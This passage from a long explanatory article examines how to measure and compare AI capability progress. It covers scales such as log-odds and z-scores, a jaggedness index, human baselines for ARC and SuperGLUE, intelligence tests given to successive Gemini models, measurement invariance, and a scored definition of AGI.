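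The S-shape is much better supported for GPQA Diamond, where the logistic curve scores 16.7 and the straight line 29.6. Yet models have already passed the ceiling that this curve predicted. All six models in OpenAI's September 2026 table score above 92%, and GPT-6 Astra is four points above the ceiling. The record had slowed down, as the curve indicated, but eight data points were too few to show where it would stop.

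## Putting different abilities on one scale

Any claim that mathematics has improved faster than reading needs a unit of progress that means the same thing on both tests. Percentage points are not clearly such a unit, because measuring the same results by the share of errors removed can reverse the comparison. Suppose a model rises from 50% to 75% on a mathematics test and from 90% to 97% on a reading test. It has gained 25 points in mathematics and only 7 in reading, but it has removed half its errors in mathematics and 70% of its errors in reading. The scores alone are not enough to decide which measure to use.

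### Points, odds, percentiles and standard deviations

Statisticians often convert scores like these to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the share of questions the model gets right. A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0, and 75% means odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of 1.10. The rise in reading takes the odds from 9 to 1 to about 32 to 1, a gain of 1.28 in log-odds, so reading wins. Log-odds have no ceiling, so they don't squeeze late progress into the last few points below 100%. They also have a concrete meaning, which chess ratings share. A lead of 100 rating points gives a player about a 64% chance of winning, however strong the opponent, and a test question can play the part of the opponent.

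Log-odds depend on an S-shaped curve called the logistic. Chess ratings originally used a different S-shaped curve, based on the bell curve. If we convert the same scores with the original chess curve, mathematics again comes out ahead.

| Unit | Mathematics, 50% to 75% | Reading, 90% to 97% | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25 | 7 | Mathematics |
| Share of errors removed | 50% | 70% | Reading |
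| Log-odds (logistic curve) | 1.10 | 1.28 | Reading |
| Bell-curve units | 0.67 | 0.60 | Mathematics |

The two curves have almost the same shape except near 0% and 100%. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) explains that chess raters dropped the bell curve because it predicted too few upsets. AI benchmark scores near the extremes are too noisy to show which curve fits better.

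Log-odds also magnify small faults in a test. Suppose 2% of the official answers in the reading test are wrong and a good reader always loses those marks. The best attainable score is then 98%, and the model's avoidable errors have fallen from 8 to 1 per hundred questions. If we count only avoidable errors, the gain in reading rises from 1.28 to 2.15. The same fault in the mathematics test would raise its gain only from 1.10 to 1.14.

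A percentile instead gives the share of people a model outscores. A commenter on *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that the best measure we can reasonably get is this share on a task we care about. Percentiles have the advantage of depending only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the test's scale doesn't change them. But the same improvement in score raises the percentile more where people's scores are bunched closely together. And once a model outscores every contestant in mathematics, its percentile can't rise any further, even if it proves a famous conjecture.

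Z-scores, which express a score as a number of standard deviations above or below the human mean, can keep rising after a model has outscored every person. But they also depend on the spread of human scores, which can determine which ability appears to have improved more. Suppose a model gains 25 points in mathematics and 7 in reading. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points in mathematics and 5 in reading, the gains are 1.25 and 1.40 standard deviations, so reading shows the larger gain. If the standard deviation in reading is 10, its gain is only 0.70. A skill that nearly all adults have mastered to the same level has a small spread, so even a slight shortfall gives a model a very low z-score.

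### Why capability may have no good y-axis

Changing the formula may not solve the problem. To show how much a model has improved, a chart needs an interval scale on its vertical axis, where every step is the same size, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has such a scale.

Two steps connect a test score to the ability people care about. The score is used to estimate what the test measures, such as skill at answering competition questions, and that skill is used to estimate a broader ability, such as being good at mathematics. Rankings can hold even when both links are loose. Someone who scores higher on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics, with a likelihood that depends on the test's reliability and construct validity. Claims about amounts need both links to be nearly exact. A person who gets six questions right out of ten is not 50% better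 at mathematics than one who gets four. Sprinting does allow such comparisons, because someone who takes twice as long to run 100 metres is about half as fast.

On this view, log-odds help with the first step at most. A gain of 1.10 is a real change in the odds of answering that kind of question correctly, but how much mathematical ability it represents is still an open question.

More elaborate statistics have the same problem. Item response theory, a family of models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the answers, needs a curve to link ability to the chance of success. The research group Epoch AI uses the logistic curve for its Capabilities Index, which combines about 50 benchmarks. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at the top and bottom fits Epoch's data about equally well (it explains 86.8% of the variation, against 86.4%). The data therefore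 can't determine which curve to use, even though the choice sets the size of the steps on the scale. If researchers stop assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, they are left with only an order, without distances.

In an early version of Epoch's index, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the later jump less impressive. Epoch suggested that the many releases in between had dulled people's reactions, or that sparse data had distorted the estimates for the older models. Lewis attributes the sizes of the jumps to the modelling assumptions.

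The choice of questions can also distort the distances between scores. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses FrontierMath as its example. If a model suddenly solves 60 more problems in a set of 300, its score rises by 20 percentage points, whether its mathematical ability has greatly improved or it has learned one trick that 60 similar problems need. An ability will therefore seem to improve in bursts if its test contains many near-identical questions.

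Several useful claims survive all this:

- One model outscores another on the same test.
- A model can now do something that no earlier model could.
- A model passed a given group of people in one ability before it passed the same group in another.

Stretching either scale would not change who scores higher, so we can also say that the best models of 2026 outscore nearly everyone at competition mathematics but read clocks less accurately than the average person tested.

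We can also safely compare some distances, if they are unequal enough. Lewis points out that we can confidently call the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea larger than the one between Iceland and the United States, even without a unit of democracy. In 2023 the best system still missed nearly half the word problems in MathQA, and three years later GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest problems in FrontierMath. Systems had already matched online workers at reading short passages by 2018, and it is hard to imagine a sensible scale on which that ability improved as much over those three years. But by the same argument, we cannot say that mathematics improved three times as fast.

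Even rankings can fail when a test mixes different skills, because the order can depend on how those skills are weighted. At one point, two of Google's older models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, had opposite strengths on FrontierMath. One solved about 40% of the problems in the easier tiers and 20% in the hardest tier, while the other solved about 60% and 5%. The second model gets the higher combined score unless the hardest tier counts for more than about 57% of the total.

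A proper scale may still be possible despite Lewis's argument. Early thermometers had similar faults, since mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, and physicists reached a true temperature scale by going back and forth between theory and measurement. They had fixed points such as freezing and boiling, while AI researchers have very few. Some AI measures have natural units, such as tokens for the length of a context window, dollars for the profit a model earns and time for the length of task it can complete. But these units measure different abilities and can't be converted into one another.

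### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed in January 2026 to compare abilities through z-scores. For each ability i, they take the model's score x, subtract the human mean μ, divide by the human standard deviation σ, and cap the result at a limit C in both directions:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) ÷ σᵢ))

The cap stops one extreme result from outweighing the rest. It also prevents the infinite values that would arise on a task no human can do, because the human scores would have no spread. Morris and colleagues use C = 3 and suggest basing the limit on a human percentile. The 99th percentile corresponds to 2.3 and the 99.9th to 3.1.

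The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped z-scores across N abilities, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[(1 ÷ N) × Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

The change between one model generation and the next is simply

ΔJ = J(new) − J(old).

J runs from 0 to C. A model scores 0 if it is equally far above people at everything or equally far below them at everything. A negative ΔJ means the profile has become smoother.

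The worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, on which the human mean is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5. ARC-AGI-1, the first set of coloured-grid puzzles in the ARC series, represents visual reasoning. Its human mean is 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 13.20 | 14.25 |
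| Mathematics z-score | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 41% | 75% |
| Visual reasoning z-score | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| J | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two abilities, J is half the gap between the z-scores, so for Gemini 2.5 Pro it is (1.99 + 1.02) ÷ 2, or 1.50. ΔJ is −0.60. The newer model is more capable on average. It is also smoother, because it gained much more in visual reasoning than in mathematics. Morris and colleagues present this to illustrate the method and don't endorse the two tests.

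A J of 1.50 is hard to interpret without knowing how uneven people's abilities are, which can be roughly estimated by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If two abilities correlate at 0.6 in people, a person's J on tests of them averages about 0.36. Fewer than 1 person in 1,000 would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's J of 1.50, and about 1 in 24 would reach Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91. However, the calculation wrongly assumes that the same population took both tests.

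### What the baselines do to the index

The mathematics scores compare the model with students who had qualified by doing well in an earlier contest. The scores on visual reasoning puzzles compare it with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. So a z-score of 1.99 in mathematics places Gemini 2.5 Pro high among talented young mathematicians, and −1.02 in visual reasoning places it low among online workers. The gap between the two scores reflects both a difference in the model's abilities and a difference between the two groups of people.

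Most ordinary adults would score close to zero on AIME, so if they had set both baselines instead, both models would probably hit the cap of 3 in mathematics. If the puzzle figures stayed the same, J would be (3 + 1.02) ÷ 2 = 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (3 − 0.47) ÷ 2, or about 1.27, for Gemini 3 Pro. These values are hypothetical, since nobody has given AIME to a representative sample of adults for this purpose, but they show that changing the comparison group could make the same two models look a third more jagged.

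Another problem with the puzzle baseline is that its standard deviation, 22.8 points, measures how much the puzzles differ in difficulty, while the formula for J needs a measure of how much people differ in ability. The baseline comes from *H-ARC*, in which LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave most participants five randomly chosen puzzles. They calculated the share of people who solved each of the 400 puzzles in the evaluation set, and the 22.8 points are the standard deviation of those shares.

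The spread among people was probably larger. About 34% of participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried and about 17% solved none, which implies a standard deviation of at least about 34 points in their individual scores. Some of that spread is luck, because five puzzles are too few to measure anyone accurately.

The 64.2% figure is also based on people having three tries at each puzzle, while the official ARC-AGI scoring allows models two. With two tries, people averaged 60.2%. The table shows J recalculated with each of these changes made separately.

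| Human baseline | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Two tries at each puzzle | 1.41 | 0.83 |
| Spread among people of 34 points (rough estimate) | 1.34 | 0.99 |
| Mathematics at the cap of 3 (hypothetical) | 2.01 | 1.27 |

J falls from the older model to the newer one in every row, so the direction of change looks reliable. The size of the fall ranges from about 0.35 to 0.75, as we would expect from Lewis's argument.

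The tests also limit how high the z-scores can go. A perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A model with perfect scores on both would therefore have a J of 0.47 and look more uneven than the typical person. GPT-6 Astra is already close to the limit on ARC-AGI-1, where its score of 98.5% gives a z-score of 1.50, so getting better at such puzzles could barely raise its z-score.

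Harder tests would remove that limit, but models could then score above the cap. Once a model passes the cap in every ability, each capped z-score equals C, their mean is also C, and J is zero. For example, if a model has z-scores of 2 in reading and 3 in mathematics, and its successor has 4 and 40, the gap grows from 1 standard deviation to 36. Yet J drops from 0.5 to 0, so ΔJ indicates that the abilities have become more even. Without the cap, the successor's J would be 18, almost entirely because of mathematics. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the cap is somewhat arbitrary. It matters little for identifying where models still fall short of people, but it makes J unsuitable for tracking how unevenly abilities grow beyond the human range.

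### Choosing and testing the comparison group

Morris and colleagues allow either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts, and think experts suit practical skills that matter for safety or the economy. Either choice is defensible if a profile uses it throughout. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same tasks as the AI systems, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. One such group could provide the baseline for every ability on a profile, but nearly all of its members would score zero on the hardest mathematics, making the z-scores there meaningless.

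Romero and Martínez-Plumed (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a scale based on the whole world population, where each level represents how rare success is. A level would then mean the same thing in reasoning as in knowledge. If success at each level were ten times rarer than at the one below, one person in 10 could do level 1 tasks and one in 100 could do level 2 tasks. That scale would end just below level 10, since there are only about eight billion people. Romero and Martínez-Plumed estimate the multiple from data instead of fixing it at ten.

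Nobody has tested the whole world's population, so Romero and Martínez-Plumed start from published results, including the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS, and use language models to extrapolate from one demographic group to another. Any errors in how those models represent people could therefore enter the scale researchers use to judge the models.

Once researchers have chosen a group, they still have to turn many people's answers into one number. Declerck and colleagues found that the human scores on SuperGLUE were calculated in different ways. On a task about word meanings, the human score of 80% was an average of individual scores. On most of the other tasks, it came from a majority vote among several workers. If five people each answer 80% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. A model scoring 90% would therefore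 score above the average person but below the majority vote. On six of the ten tasks, only workers who had scored at or above the median in a training round went on to the real test, so the human score also came from a select group.

Using the best human result sets a still higher baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at designing research experiments, recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. If the scores follow a bell curve, the better of two attempts will on average be about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.5. The best attempt is a reasonable baseline for claiming that AI surpasses experts, but it should not be treated as equivalent to an average from another test by calling both "human level".

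The ARC puzzles show how much such choices can change the human baseline within one family of tests. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post, traced several of the baseline figures to their sources.

| Test | Human figure | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | One person who tried all 100 private puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | Average online worker, three tries |
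| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | Every puzzle had at least two people who solved some or all of it |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 53% or lower | Average participant |

GPT-6 Astra's 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 is five points below the 100% human line on the official leaderboard and more than 40 points above the average participant's score. The human line is weaker evidence than it looks, because about nine or ten people tried each puzzle and two successes were enough to count it as solvable. With nine people, a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve would still pass that check about 26% of the time.

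Incentives also affect human scores. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each solution, so they could earn more by skipping hard puzzles than by persisting with them. LeGris and colleagues paid online workers $10, mostly for taking part, and 242 of the 946 people in the evaluation group left without finishing. The average could be anywhere from 55.9%, if the dropouts would have failed all their remaining puzzles, to 68.9%, if they would have solved them all. LeGris and colleagues warn that their figure reflects what online workers typically do at that rate of pay, not human ability in general. They consider it a more durable finding that 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person.

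Readers can allow for these differences only if researchers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers must also report human performance statistics, the testing conditions, the resources people could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, they must explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. If the same rule applied to memory tests, developers would have to explain why their long-text recall scores have no human baseline.

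## Human intelligence tests given to successive models

Human intelligence tests avoid one of the jaggedness index's problems, because every subtest has the same comparison group. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues gave one of these tests to models from 2024, then built a harder test and gave it to six Gemini models. They concluded that reasoning in words had developed far faster than reasoning about pictures. Their results support this for the older models but not for the newest ones.

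### Six models on the Wechsler scale

The human test was the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard clinical test that normally gives four index scores:

- Verbal comprehension covers defining words, general knowledge and explaining how two things are alike.
- Working memory covers repeating digits, sorting letters and numbers into order, and mental arithmetic.
- Perceptual reasoning covers completing visual patterns, fitting puzzle pieces together, balancing pictured scales and spotting what is missing from a picture.
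- Processing speed depends on fast work with a pencil, so the researchers left it out. Without it, the test gives no overall IQ.

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues had already published these results and described the procedure in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024). They turned the questions into prompts, clinical psychologists scored the answers, and the comparison group was people aged 25 to 29. The prompts stayed close to the test manual, which caused some confusion. For example, one model replied that it was a text-based assistant and couldn't hear the digits.

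| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 52 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

These are standard scores, so the human mean is 100. Most verbal and memory scores are at or above the 99th percentile, and most perceptual scores are below the 1st. The gap between verbal and perceptual scores ranges from 64 to 89 points, and only about 2 people in 1,000 have a gap that large. The 2026 paper swaps the perceptual scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, but the table follows the 2024 version because it fits the subtest scores better.

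Two models were exceptions. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached only the 82nd percentile in verbal comprehension, mainly because it scored at the 9th percentile in vocabulary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 10th percentile in perceptual reasoning. It scored at the 25th percentile on visual patterns and the 50th on pictured scales, whereas its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus, had scored at the 0.1st on both. It did no better than the other models at finding the missing part of a picture. Perceptual reasoning was therefore already improving in 2024, but only on some tasks.

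*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) tested three of the same models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on vision alone. It used 51 tests, more than half of them from clinical batteries. Each model scored more than two standard deviations below the healthy mean, which clinicians treat as an impairment, on 16 to 18 of the 50 tests with suitable norms. The models did about as well as people at recognising ordinary objects, but much worse at comparing simple features such as line lengths or making out partly hidden shapes. Their weakness was therefore narrower than a perceptual score near 50 suggests.

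### Floors and ceilings

The Wechsler scale was poorly suited to tracking later progress. Its subtest scores run from 1 to 19, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so they stop three standard deviations above and below the mean. The jaggedness index, capped at 3, has the same limit. All six models scored 19 on repeating digits and 1 on finding what was missing from a picture, so neither subtest could separate them. A model better at repeating digits would still have scored 19.

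The forward digit test stops at nine digits, a ceiling that 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29 reach. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested six open models from 2024 on longer strings and found that the models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly. On the Wechsler scale, such a model gets the same score as one that can repeat only nine.

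Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built the AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quotient) Benchmark to avoid these limits. It has nine subtests and 428 multiple-choice questions. The 184 vocabulary questions tend to use rare words such as "investiture". The four memory subtests have 18 questions each, with strings of 2 to 1,600 numbers or letters. The visual subtests include 49 pictures from an image generator, each with an important part edited out, such as a backpack's straps.

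The most informative subtests are two sets of 39 algebra questions built on the same mathematical framework, one in words and the other in pictures. In one of the harder text questions, three hearts balance a rectangle and a triangle, two rectangles balance two squares and a heart, and three squares balance a heart and a triangle. The model has to choose what will balance five rectangles, and the answer is two hearts and three triangles. For example, if a heart weighs 8, a triangle 13, a rectangle 11 and a square 7, both sides weigh 55. In the image version, the model is shown drawings of similar scales with a question mark where the answer should go. A model that reasons equally well from words and pictures should get about the same score on both sets.

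The table gives the percentage of correct answers, along with the score expected from guessing.

| Subtest | Guessing | Flash 1.5 | Pro 1.5 | Flash 2.5 | Pro 2.5 | Flash 3.0 | Pro 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 20 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Algebra in text | 20 | 46.2 | 61.5 | 87.2 | 89.7 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Matching digits | 25 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
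| Reversing digits | 25 | 38.9 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting digits | 25 | 61.1 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting letters and digits | 25 | 50.0 | 77.8 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Visual patterns | 20 | 28.9 | 35.6 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 84.4 | 80.0 |
| Algebra in images | 20 | 30.8 | 28.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 92.3 | 97.4 |
| Missing parts of pictures | 25 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 69.4 | 79.6 |

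These models are three generations in two sizes, Flash and the larger Pro, although the 2026 paper describes them as six generations. Part of the rise from one column to the next is therefore due to model size.

Models soon reached or neared the maximum score on parts of the new test too. Vocabulary, which accounts for 43% of the questions, was nearly saturated from the start, and the memory subtests were fully saturated by Gemini 3.0 Flash. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is unlikely to detect changes in future models.

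The memory scores are also less precise than they look. With 18 questions, each answer changes the score by 5.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval for 1.5 Flash's 50.0% on sorting letters and digits runs from 27.8% to 72.2%. The paper gives perfect scores an interval of 100% to 100%, but this is an artefact of its method, which repeatedly resamples the model's own answers and so finds no errors when there were none. A standard exact calculation puts the lower limit for a perfect score at about 81%.

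### Text and images

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 15 points higher on the text version of the algebra test than on the image version. The gap was 33, 18, 21 and 3 points for the next four models, and 0 for 3.1 Pro. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues write that quantitative reasoning developed far faster in text, which describes the first four models fairly well. Over the whole period, however, the image score rose more, by 67 points compared with 51 for text. Gemini models first passed 85% in text with 2.5 Flash and in images with 3.0 Flash, about one generation later.

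The 1.5 models scored around 30% on the image version, which is hard to distinguish from guessing because their confidence intervals include the 20% expected by chance. The later rise is much too large to be luck, with intervals of 53.8% to 82.1% for 2.5 Pro and 87.1% to 100% for 3.1 Pro. But Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of 39 questions right in each format, so the test was too easy to show whether a gap between the formats remains on harder problems.

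In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave three human tests to ten models, most of them from 2025. In one test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses marks for opening a box without good reason. On the easier image version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 across three runs, with wide variation, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.00 every time. On the harder image version, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.79. GPT-5's score in one image condition rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information.

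Unlike the models, people did better with pictures than with text. They averaged 81% on visual pattern puzzles and about 44% on text puzzles, while GPT-5 scored 54% on the multiple-choice version of the text puzzles. This comparison is weaker than the algebra one because the text puzzles were new questions rather than translations of the pictures, and only nine people tried them. Still, it suggests that pictures are not harder for everyone.

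The gap between text and image tasks also narrowed in another developer's models. *CogGym* (2026) measures how closely models' answers match people's average answers in psychology experiments, rather than the models' ability. On text tasks, GPT-4o accounted for 52% of the variation in people's answers and the newer GPT-5.2 for 51%. On image tasks, the figure rose from 30% to 47%. Groups of people predicted one another's answers far better, at 93% on text tasks and 95% on image tasks.

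A single IQ score for a model doesn't show whether it took the test as text or images. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) ranks models on Mensa Norway's online test using data from the website TrackingAI. The top ten were all text-only, led by OpenAI's o3 with 135, and versions that worked from images ranked lower. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* reports that in 2026 TrackingAI gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an IQ of 141, while a rival site, AI IQ, put it near 131. The Mensa test is public, so some models may have scored higher because its questions were in their training data.

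### Slow progress or none

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also describe progress in organising visual information as "largely stagnant". The main evidence is the subtest on missing parts of pictures. Scores were flat across the first three models, at 53% to 55%, but then rose to 63%, 69% and 80%. Among the larger models, scores rose 8 points from 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro and 16 points from 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro. The confidence intervals for the first and last models overlap slightly (39% to 67% and 65% to 90%), but by a standard test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 200.

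It would be fairer to call this subtest slow to improve. Its score rose less than any other except vocabulary, which had almost no room to rise. There is no human baseline to show whether 80% is a poor score, because the researchers scaled the benchmark against models, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the reference.

To measure progress across the whole benchmark, they fitted a regression with this form:

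log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of model version + effect of subtest + effect of question

By this estimate, the odds of a correct answer were 52 times as high for 3.1 Pro as for 1.5 Flash, with a confidence interval of 27 to 101. That is strong evidence that the newer models are better overall. But the regression assumes that progress is even, because it has only one effect for each model version, which applies equally to all nine subtests. Testing whether some abilities improved faster than others would require a separate effect for each combination of version and subtest.

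Progress was probably uneven all the same. Calculated directly from the table, the odds of a correct answer rose about 3-fold for missing parts of pictures, 10-fold for visual patterns and 86-fold for algebra in images. The last figure is unstable because 3.1 Pro made only one mistake. Still, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large between the missing-parts and image algebra subtests less than 1% of the time. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the calculation compares the two subtests that turned out to differ most.

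Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report a similar pattern in visual reasoning for OpenAI's models, from o1 to GPT-5.4. They suspect that the models' architecture is holding back visual reasoning, but the closing gap in algebra makes a fixed architectural limit less likely.

### Whether the tests measure the same thing in models

A score at the 99.9th percentile in working memory means little if the test doesn't measure working memory in a model. Psychologists face a similar problem when they give a test to people from two countries, and they ask whether it has measurement invariance, meaning that it measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal condition:

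F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the underlying ability, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. If two test-takers have the same level of ability y, knowing which group they belong to should tell us nothing more about their likely scores. Researchers usually check this with a simple model of each question:

score on question i = αᵢ + λᵢ × ability + error

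The constant αᵢ reflects how easy the question is, and λᵢ reflects how strongly the score depends on the ability. Under strong invariance, both are the same in the two groups.

Digit span, the task of repeating a string of digits, almost certainly fails this condition. The examiner reads the digits aloud once, so a person has to remember them, and a weak memory lowers the score. A model can copy the digits because they stay in its context window while it answers. In the AIQ version, the model only has to pick which of four options is identical to a string it is shown, which would take little memory for a person looking at the same page.

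To check how much memory affected human scores in the token search, Haznitrama and colleagues let people see their previous moves, as models do. The average score of 11 people rose from 0.900 to 0.981, so memory accounted for about four-fifths of the marks they had lost. Some models scored near zero on the hardest image version despite having the full history. The same score could therefore reflect forgetfulness in a person and poor use of visible information in a model.

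Reversing digits requires a model to rearrange them rather than just repeat them. The smallest model in the 2024 Wechsler study, Gemini Nano, repeated nine digits forwards but only three backwards, a difference that only about 1% of people match or exceed. De Langis and colleagues found the same imbalance with longer sequences. Most of their models repeated over 50 digits forwards but only 11 to 20 backwards, while people average seven forwards and five backwards. The researchers call the memory comparison with people "inherently flawed".

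*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models, including some very small ones. The models did better than people at repeating nine digits forwards (75.0% correct against 32.7%) but worse at repeating three digits backwards (61.1% against 96.1%). In another test, people heard a word list several times and recalled about 1.5 more words after each repetition, while the models' recall fell slightly. The list stayed in the models' context window, so repetition gave them no new information.

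A test of interference may better match what working memory means in people. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that models' accuracy at retrieving the right item fell towards zero as competing information built up, even when all of it fitted easily in the context window. The difficulty for a model is selecting the right information rather than storing it.

Differences in testing conditions also make successive models hard to compare. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker has to work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. De Langis and colleagues found that the 2024 models they tested sorted 27% to 44% of cards correctly, compared with 70% to 80% for people. Haznitrama and colleagues found that several newer models reached the human range. Some of the improvement is probably real, but Haznitrama and colleagues generally let models reason step by step.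 De Langis and colleagues did not, because people have to answer quickly.

Formal tests of invariance need many people and many models to answer the same questions, and the clearest results so far concern personality. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three language models took a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, their answers did not group into the five traits found in people, and the usual statistical model fitted their answers poorly. A common reliability check sometimes gave good results despite these problems.

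Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and design new ones. Their argument is strong against claims that a model has a certain IQ or an exceptional working memory, but weaker against using the tests only to record performance. For example, a model that can't tell that a face has no nose has a practical problem, whatever we call the missing ability.

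The mismatch may also be shrinking. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of their tests were hardest for models and for people. The order of difficulty for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's about as closely as people's matched one another's, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. For the other eight models, the correlations were near zero or negative. A similar order of difficulty is not enough to establish invariance, but a test without it is unlikely to measure the same ability in models and people.

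## Scoring models against a full list of human cognitive abilities

The Wechsler test didn't measure hearing, or whether a model could learn something today and still know it next week. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers a much longer list of abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses CHC theory to break human ability into parts, gives points for each and adds them up. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

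### Ten domains worth ten points each

The ten domains are knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each corresponds closely to one or more of the broad abilities in CHC theory. Each is worth ten points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, their name for fluid reasoning, has four points for induction (working out a hidden rule), two for deduction, two for theory of mind (working out what other people believe or know), one for planning, and one for adapting when a rule changes without warning.

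Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks with examples instead of setting a fixed exam, and a grader judges by hand whether a model can do them, using the best tests available at the time. They often name an existing dataset and a pass mark, but they usually treat passing as necessary but not sufficient, because a model can do well on a dataset without mastering the task behind it. Graders should also try reworded questions, in case the model saw the originals in training. The appendices are often more lenient than this. For example, a score above 95% on GSM8K is enough for both arithmetic points, provided the model passes checks for memorisation and robustness.

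The scoring for reading and writing works like this.

| Ability | Points | Main evidence for a pass | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and words | 1 | Questions such as how many r's are in "raspberry" | 0 | 1 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | Pass marks for sentences, paragraphs and long documents | 2 | 3 |
| Writing | 3 | At least 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, a graduate admissions exam | 3 | 3 |
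| English usage | 3 | Judging grammar, and finding typos in a paragraph and in a multi-page document | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | | 6 | 10 |

Reading comprehension has one point for each length of text. For sentences, a score above 85% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, is strong evidence of a pass. For paragraphs, a model must pass three datasets, with pass marks between 80% and 90%. For documents, it needs more than 55% on LongBench v2 and a hallucination rate below 1% on another test. The 55% mark is slightly higher than the 53.7% that human experts scored with a 15-minute limit.

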